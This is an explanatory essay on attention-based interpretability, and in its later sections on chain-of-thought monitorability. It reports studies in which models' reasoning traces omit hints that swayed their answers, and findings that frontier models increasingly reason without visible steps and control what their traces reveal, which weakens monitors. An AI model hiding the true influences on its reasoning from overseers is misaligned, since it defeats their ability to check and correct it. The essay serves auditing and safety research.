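Length is still not enough, because vectors can cancel out. If two tokens have the value vectors (5, 0) and (−5, 0) and each has a weight of 0.1, they add 0.5 and −0.5 to the first entry, and the total is zero. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore include direction as well. If o is the head's output and vⱼ is the value vector of token j, its contribution weight is

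cⱼ = aⱼ × (length of vⱼ / length of o) × cos(o, vⱼ).

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Contribution weights sum to 1, as attention weights do, but they can be negative. For the toy row with "3 plus 6", the three measures are:

| Token | Attention weight | Weight × length | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 0.644 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
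| "3" | 0.237 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| "plus" | 0.032 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| "6" | 0.087 | 0.28 | 0.13 |

These measures describe what a token adds to the output of one head or layer, but not whether the final answer depends on that output. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) accounts for both by multiplying each token's attention weight and value length by the head's causal effect, measured by activation patching. A token then scores highly only if it adds a lot to the output of a head that strongly affects the answer.

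### Information that has moved to another token

By the second layer of a transformer, a token's vector already contains information from earlier tokens. Attention to that token's position in a later layer can therefore retrieve information that came from a different word.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) traces a clear case. A language model receives an opening angle bracket, "u", a comma and "v", and has to predict the closing bracket. To do so, it needs to know that a bracket is open. In layer 1, attention appears to carry this information from the bracket to the position of "v". When the researchers removed what the layer's attention had written at "v", the probability of a closing bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.015. A map of a later layer might show strong attention to "v", although what the head needs there is the fact that a bracket is open. (The removal also deleted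 anything else that attention had brought to "v" in that layer, so the bracket may not explain the whole drop.)

The same mechanism explains how models still solved some math problems after Zhu and colleagues blocked all attention from generated tokens to the question.

An attention weight measures how well a query matched a key, but doesn't show which features produced the match. In this example, the researchers examined the parameters behind the queries and keys and found two likely reasons for the attention to the bracket: a general tendency to attend to preceding tokens, and a tendency to pass information forward at formatting boundaries. Either tendency could produce the same weight in an attention map.

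### Other paths through the network

Attention is also only one route by which information reaches the output. Each layer adds its result to a token's existing vector, so information already in the vector can reach later layers unchanged. A head with a striking attention pattern may add something that another head also supplies or that a later layer cancels.

Researchers often test an attention head by setting its output to zero. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines this practice in GPT-2 small and warns that either outcome can mislead. If the model gave its answer a probability close to 1, removing a head can lower that probability without changing the predicted token, so the head wrongly appears useless. If performance drops, the drop counts as evidence only if it is larger than the effect of removing comparable heads, measured on data not used to choose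 the head.

The same problem affects the attention weights that some newer transformers use to set how much each layer takes from the outputs of earlier layers. In the model that *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) examines, the feedforward parts gave the original token vectors less than half as much weight as the most recent output. But removing the original vectors lowered the log probability of the correct answer by 6.38, compared with 1.25 for removing the most recent output.

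### Tests on current language models

The 2019 experiments mostly used networks with one attention layer, though a few used BERT. Current language models have thousands of attention heads and generate text instead of choosing a label, so the 2019 results may not apply to them.

Cunningham and Cirone tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They ranked the tokens in each head by raw attention, by weight times value length, by a version that also accounts for the size of the layer's output, and by contribution weight. They set the value vectors of the highest-ranked tokens to zero and measured how much worse the models predicted math problems and web text. If a ranking is good, removing its top tokens should hurt predictions much more than removing its bottom tokens. Contribution weights did best for every model and removal rate,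 and raw attention did worst.

The test somewhat favors measures that include value vectors, because it removes value vectors. It also leaves out attention sinks, whose removal does disproportionate damage. Even so, most studies of reasoning steps rely on raw attention weights, which came last in the test.

How well raw attention explains a model's output also depends on the task. *ICE* (2026) scores explanations by a win rate and counts anything below 50% as misleading. For a Llama-3.2 model, attention scored 86.4% when the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but only 53.2% on short film reviews. Gradients, which the 2019 studies used as a yardstick, were often worse. Win rates fell below 50% in 18 of the 56 English deletion tests, and most of those 18 used gradients. Gradients sometimes gave the most importance to function words at the start of a sentence. Explanations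 that agreed better with human judgments were no more faithful, which supports distinguishing plausible explanations from faithful ones.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed the attention weights directly by raising the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks before the softmax in every head. They chose these tokens because earlier work had suggested that they help carry context forward. Attention to them rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in Llama-3.2-1B. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B. In OPT, gains at some distances canceled out losses at others, and a larger Llama model's predictions may have become worse.

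They conclude that these tokens matter through the information in their vectors, not the amount of attention they receive, but the evidence is limited. They found no improvement at distances of 40 to 90, but confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five positions back. Changing every head at once could also have caused harm that hid a benefit. The safer conclusion is that more attention to a type of token does not by itself make a model use it better. Targeted changes can still help, as the experiments on worked examples and instructions showed.

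### Counting letters

*Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of attention and influence in reasoning. A model receives one letter per turn and has to say which of two target letters appeared more often. The main condition has 40 letters, 22 of one kind and 18 of the other, in random order. The researchers fix the model's reply to "WAIT" until the last letter. The model then answers either directly or after writing out its reasoning.

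The task has a known correct method, in which every letter counts equally. To see how much each one actually counted, Xue and colleagues fitted the regression

y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀x₄₀.

Here y is the model's final score for one target letter minus its score for the other. Each xᵢ is 1 if the letter at position i is the first target, −1 if it is the second, and 0 if it is neither. The weight wᵢ estimates the influence of position i. If w₄₀ is 0.5 and w₂₀ is 0.05, the last letter affects the answer ten times as much as the one in the middle. Because the letters were in random order, the weights reflect real effects of the input on the answer.

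The study covered seven models, the largest of which uses 12 billion parameters per token. When the models answered directly, the last few letters had by far the most influence, the first had a little, and those in the middle had almost none. On average, these direct answers were about as good as an uninformed guess. With reasoning, the models did better, and the letters had nearly equal influence.

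The weights are nearly even largely because the models became accurate. The two counts always differ by four in this condition, so if a model is always right and equally confident every time, the regression gives every position the same weight. The conclusion still holds, because a model can't reliably tell 22 from 18 without using the letters in the middle.

In four of the models, Xue and colleagues also measured attention as the model answered. They recorded five layers and used separate trials to select the heads responsible for 90% of the attention to the letters. They rescaled the weights to sum to 1 over the letters so that neither an attention sink elsewhere in the text nor the length of the reasoning could distort the pattern.

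| | Influence of the letters | Attention to the letters at the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Mostly the last few, a little from the first | Mostly the last, some on the first |
| Answer after reasoning | Nearly even | Still mostly the first and last |

For direct answers, an attention map would have shown roughly which letters mattered. After the model reasoned, the map would have made it look as if the model still ignored the middle of the sequence, though those letters influenced the answer about as much as the others.

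The model's own text resolves the contradiction. Suppose it counts the letters and writes that there are 22 As and 18 Bs. Changing any A to a B, wherever it appears, would make the totals 21 and 19. Every letter therefore affects the totals equally, and the totals determine the answer. When the model answers, it only needs to attend to the totals, because it already attended to the letters while counting.

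Individual trials fit this account. In examples with 20 letters, attention moved through the letters in order as the model counted, and in one example it went through them again during a check. When the model answered, part of its attention went to the counts and conclusions it had written. A method that looks only at the final step misses indirect influence through this earlier text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) follows influence through the text generated along the way. Adding this approach to five existing methods improved them in all 40 deletion tests on two question sets with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B.

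Xue and colleagues did not alter the written counts or block attention to them, so the attention to the counts does not prove that the answer depended on them. They chose the individual trials as illustrations, although most others they inspected looked similar. They also do not know whether larger models, or models that receive all the letters in a single prompt, would behave the same way.

Xue and colleagues also can't rule out that the models had already kept a running count as the letters arrived, and that reasoning only made this count easier to use. The position of the last letter could hold the count, so the model would have good reason to attend there. High attention to the last letter therefore fits both a model that neglects the other letters and one that has already counted them. Xue and colleagues suggest checking whether the activations after each letter contain the running count.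 They also propose giving models correct counts, with uninformative text of the same length as a control, and changing the counts that models write to see whether the answers change too.

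## Do attention statistics make a model's reasoning more transparent?

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how developers now often use one model to review another's actions and reasoning trace. Attention weights can mislead as a check on the trace, even though they come from the model's computation and the trace is only text. In the letter-counting study, the weights at the answer wrongly indicated which letters had mattered. How much attention can help depends on what one wants to know about the trace.

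### Three questions about a trace

Is the trace readable? A person or a monitoring model can judge this from the text alone, and attention weights add almost nothing.

The direct test of whether a model's answer depended on its reasoning trace is to edit the trace and see whether the answer changes. Attention can suggest which steps to edit first, especially in the heads that attend to the trace while the model writes its answer.

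A trace can be readable and determine the answer, yet leave out what led the model to reason that way. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) makes a related distinction between monitoring for influence (why the model gave this answer) and monitoring for process (which steps it took).

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) plants reasons in the trace to test separately whether a model's output depends on them and whether the model discloses that. One planted thought was an instruction to leave out Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. Planted thoughts like this shaped what the models wrote, but the models did not disclose this influence.

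### A hint that the trace leaves out

Suppose a model is asked which planet has the shortest day: (A) Earth, (B) Mars, (C) Jupiter or (D) Venus. The correct answer is Jupiter, but the prompt includes a sentence of a kind researchers often use in these tests: "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (B)." The model writes, "Smaller planets spin faster. Mars is the smallest of the four, so its day is the shortest," and then answers (B).

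Without the professor's sentence, the model answers (C) in 19 of 20 attempts. With it, the model answers (B) in 15 of 20, and the trace never mentions the professor. The attention weights, with the sink removed, might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

| Text receiving attention | Average share from the trace | Share from the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options | 0.35 | 0.10 |
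| Professor's hint | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Trace so far | 0.60 | 0.89 |

The hint led the model to argue for Mars in its trace, but the final row of the attention map makes it look as if the model ignored the hint. If the question has 60 tokens, the hint 15 and the trace 75, evenly spread attention would give the hint 10% of that row, but it gets only 1%. The map correctly shows that the answer relies on the trace. If we changed the trace to end with Jupiter, the answer would probably change too.

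The 5% of attention that goes from the trace to the hint could be a useful clue that the hint influenced the answer. It isn't proof, because the model might attend to the hint just as much when the professor's opinion doesn't affect its answer. A smaller share wouldn't rule out influence either, since the hint's content could have reached the trace through later tokens in the prompt. Only comparing the answers with and without the hint in the prompt shows that the hint changed the answer, and that comparison requires no attention weights.

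Finding where a hint takes effect is harder. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes restarting the model from different points in the trace, as *Thought Anchors* did, to see how the sentences a hint encouraged shift the final answers. A hint might cause one bad step early on, or it might slightly bias many steps, with the effect adding up without any sentence looking suspicious.

### How often do traces mention a hint?

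*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews the earlier experiments. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as worked examples whose correct options followed a pattern, or an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features changed models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. That same year, Lanham and colleagues tested how much Claude models' answers depended on their written reasoning by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. The dependence varied considerably from task to task.

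In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models on multiple-choice questions containing six types of hint. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The reasoning traces that left out the hint were longer on average, so a long trace may still omit something that influenced the answer.

Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 responses. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The trace acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model. The rates were lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and hints that invited the model to agree with someone's opinion (53.9%).

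These rates depend heavily on how researchers decide whether a trace has acknowledged a hint. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In one comparison, classifiers agreed barely more often than chance on hints based on someone's opinion. The higher rates in the newer study therefore don't show that models have become more open. The hint's content may also have had little to do with some of the changed answers, because even small changes to a prompt can change a model's answer.

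*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It applied other tests to such traces, including one that replaces the trace with filler tokens. Its argument is fair if faithfulness means that the answer depends on the written steps. In the planet example, the false claim about small planets does lead to the answer. But an auditor checking the trace for outside influence would still not learn that the professor had influenced the answer.

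### Hard problems without a trace

The evidence on hints comes from models that write out their reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) were fairly optimistic about such models in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Monitors that read the trace did better than those that saw only actions, longer traces were generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning did not reduce monitorability much.

A year later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of frontier models before release. Many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. One of these properties is the need to write out reasoning. Without written steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best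 of about 6 minutes, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the tests.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) used a broader set of tasks and reached a similar estimate. Without written reasoning, the model probably succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because the model solved nearly every task. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

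OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models with lower perplexity after pretraining, meaning they predict text better, also solve harder problems without a reasoning trace. Some changes in architecture have the same effect. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect proxies for monitorability but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and asks all frontier developers to publish such data. OpenAI and the UK institute also find that models are getting better at controlling what their traces reveal.

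If a model can solve a problem without writing out any steps, a trace that it does write may have little to do with how it found the answer. Attention weights are a poor substitute for the missing steps. They show where each head got its information, but the intermediate results are in the activations, and we can't tell from the weights what the network calculated.

### Attention and monitorability during training

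Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, measured attention and monitorability in the same models. They trained Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and the right format, but did not reward the models for being open about their reasons. They trained different versions on math, code, science, instructions with checkable constraints, or mixtures of these.

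To measure monitorability, the researchers added hints that pointed to wrong answers, and a second model judged whether each trace showed the hint's influence. Their score, g-mean², combines how often the second model catches this influence with how often it avoids false alarms.

1. Suppose the model picks the hinted answer in three of four attempts with the hint and in one of four without it. The hint raises the rate from 0.25 to 0.75, so it accounts for 0.5 / 0.75, or two-thirds, of the hinted answers.
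2. Suppose the monitor detects the hint's influence in one of the three traces that led to the hinted answer. Its raw detection rate is 1/3. Dividing by 2/3 gives 0.5, because the monitor can't be expected to detect an influence that wasn't there.
3. Multiply this by the square root of the product of two rates: how often the monitor correctly reports no influence when there was no hint, and how often it does so when there was a hint but the model didn't follow it. With no false alarms, the factor is 1 and the score stays at 0.5.

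If the monitor had detected the hint in two of the three traces, the score would have been 1. One judgment can therefore double a problem's score, although averaging over many problems reduces this noise.

Monitorability often rose early in training, but the gains depended on the data. Qwen3-4B reached a peak score of 0.633 when trained on all types of data, compared with 0.542 without the instruction data. Training on science alone slightly reduced its monitorability on science questions. Better task performance did not reliably come with higher monitorability.

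Xiong and colleagues divided the text into prompt, reasoning trace and answer. They measured the share of attention from the trace and the answer to each earlier segment, averaged over tokens, heads and layers. In versions of the models with higher monitorability, the trace and the answer both tended to attend more to the prompt. The answer also tended to attend less to the trace, contrary to the expectation that an answer attends closely to an honest trace.

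Shorter traces could explain the whole pattern, because the prompt gets a larger share of attention when the trace is shorter, even if attention is spread evenly. The study's own results give this explanation some support. After training on math, the smaller model had an average monitorability of 0.36 with a response limit of 4,096 tokens, compared with 0.29 with a limit of 8,192.

The sink may also affect the results. The researchers left the first token and the formatting tokens out of all three segments but didn't rescale the remaining weights, so a shrinking sink would increase attention to those segments. They also measured attention only on questions without hints, so the data can't show whether a model attended to a hint that its trace left out.

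There is no evidence that the link is causal. Training changed the models in many ways at once, and the researchers didn't alter attention to test whether monitorability would change. They acknowledge that a model can attend more to information without integrating it. They also warn of a "false sense of monitorability", because their main test changes the prompt and a model that is very sensitive to its prompt could score well even if its answer depends little on its trace.

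To check this, they edited the conclusion at the end of a trace and tested whether the answer followed. For Qwen3-4B, answers tended to follow the edit more often in versions with higher monitorability, for most types of question. The results for the smaller model were more mixed. The paper's abstract attributes the gains in monitorability to attention to the prompt "rather than stronger causal reliance on reasoning traces", but the editing test is the better measure of causal reliance, and for Qwen3-4B it suggests that reliance rose with monitorability. The model's answers may have come to depend more on the trace even though the model attended to it less.

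### Concentrated attention and readable reasoning

Concentrated attention does not necessarily mean that we can understand a model's reasoning. A row with nearly all its weight on one token is easier to describe than a diffuse one. But Wen and colleagues' parity models also developed concentrated attention when they trained without steps, and those models wrote no reasoning for a monitor to read.

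Their attention was easy to interpret because the researchers had chosen the secret bits and knew which ones the model needed. In the planet example, a head with 95% of its weight on "(B)" could be attending to an answer option, the professor's hint or the conclusion of the trace. Each would mean something very different, but the entropy would be the same.

Xiong and colleagues report a correlation of about −0.82 between next-token entropy and monitorability for the smaller model on medical questions. This result could easily be misquoted as being about attention entropy.

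Part of that correlation could also come from how the score is calculated. The researchers skipped problems where the hint didn't make the hinted answer more common, but with only four responses per hinted prompt, some problems will pass this filter by chance. If the hint had no real effect on a problem, the monitor correctly finds no sign of it, and the problem scores 0. A model whose answers vary less at random will have fewer such problems, so its average score could be higher even if its traces are no more transparent.

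### Attention to the question and the absence of reasoning

A forum study of Llama-2-7b makes the opposite mistake. It used nine short prompts. In one, a coin is in a jar, the jar is in a crate, the crate is in a garage, and the model has to name the room. The study reports that 85% of attention stayed on the question and less than 10% went to the explanation the model was writing. It concludes that the model retrieves facts that match keywords and does not reason.

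The 85% is close to what attention spread evenly over the visible tokens would produce early in a response. If the question has 34 tokens and the model has written 6, the question makes up 85% of the visible text. The attention sink on the first token also dominates this model's later layers. That token belongs to the prompt, so the sink counts as attention to the question unless the calculation excludes it. In at least one test, the prompt's share of attention later fell from over 80% to about 40%, roughly equal to the share on nearby text.

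Even if a model really did attend more to the question, that wouldn't rule out reasoning. In one of the prompts, A is 3, B is 2 and C is A plus B. A model has to get the 3 and the 2 from the question to calculate C.

The study's other evidence has similar problems. Swapping activations between prompts that gave the same facts in a different order changed the score for the correct answer by less than 8% in every case. The study treats this as a failure to follow the logic, but a good reasoner should also give the same answer whatever order the facts come in.

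A more interesting finding is that the answer "garage" already had a high score at the first step. The study equates a score of about 15 with a probability of 99%, but calculating a probability also requires the scores of the other tokens. If the model did favor the answer that early, the written explanation was probably unnecessary for this easy question. The model could still have combined the facts internally, and it could still need written steps for harder problems.

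### What an auditor can measure and report

Outside auditors usually can't obtain attention weights for commercial models, and often can't obtain the full trace either. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists what developers offered in May 2026. OpenAI gave users summaries of the reasoning and a count of the reasoning tokens. Anthropic could return full traces or summaries, but some of its models omitted both by default. Google displayed its models' reasoning in a console. A summary may leave out the sentence that mentions a hint, and nobody can use a summary to compute attention to the original trace.

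Someone who sees only a model's answer can miss an influence that the model acknowledges in its trace. In Young's study, a keyword search found acknowledgments of the hints in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of the answers that followed. Young concludes that the models recognize the influence and suppress it in their answers, but some omissions may just reflect brevity, since answers are usually shorter than traces.

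An auditor can compute every attention weight in an open-weight model, but storing them all for a long text takes a lot of space. A 10,000-token text has about 50 million weights per head. The smallest Llama 3.1 model has 1,024 heads, so the total is about 51 billion weights, or 102 gigabytes at two bytes each. Doubling the text's length quadruples the total. Saving only the weights from the tokens of a 200-token answer takes a manageable 4 gigabytes or so, but an auditor can't use those weights to see what shaped the reasoning trace.

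Causal tests can require a lot of computation. Resampling each sentence 100 times, as in *Thought Anchors*, takes more than 14,000 continuations for a trace of 144 sentences. Adding and removing hints takes much less computation and works through an ordinary interface, which is how Young tested all 12 models. Attention is most useful for choosing a few sentences to resample.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a broader way to report on monitoring, based on five conditions that must hold for monitoring to work and one indicator for each. Because the conditions form a chain, the earliest one to fail shows where monitoring first broke down. The indicators can show that monitorability has declined even if the exact cause is unknown.

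An auditor who had run the planet test on many questions could responsibly report: "Adding the hint changed 120 of 500 answers to the hinted option, compared with 15 for a neutral sentence of the same length. The trace mentioned the hint in 48 of the 120 cases. When we changed the conclusion of the trace, the answer changed in 90 of 100 tests." (These numbers are again invented.) The report should also name the model version and the types of hint, since the results may not apply to other versions or hints.

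An auditor could cite attention in such a report as the reason for testing a particular sentence, stating the heads and layers measured, the treatment of the attention sink, and the even-attention baseline. If deleting that sentence changed the answer, the auditor could report that too. The auditor could not conclude that the model had ignored the professor's hint just because the hint received 1% of the attention.
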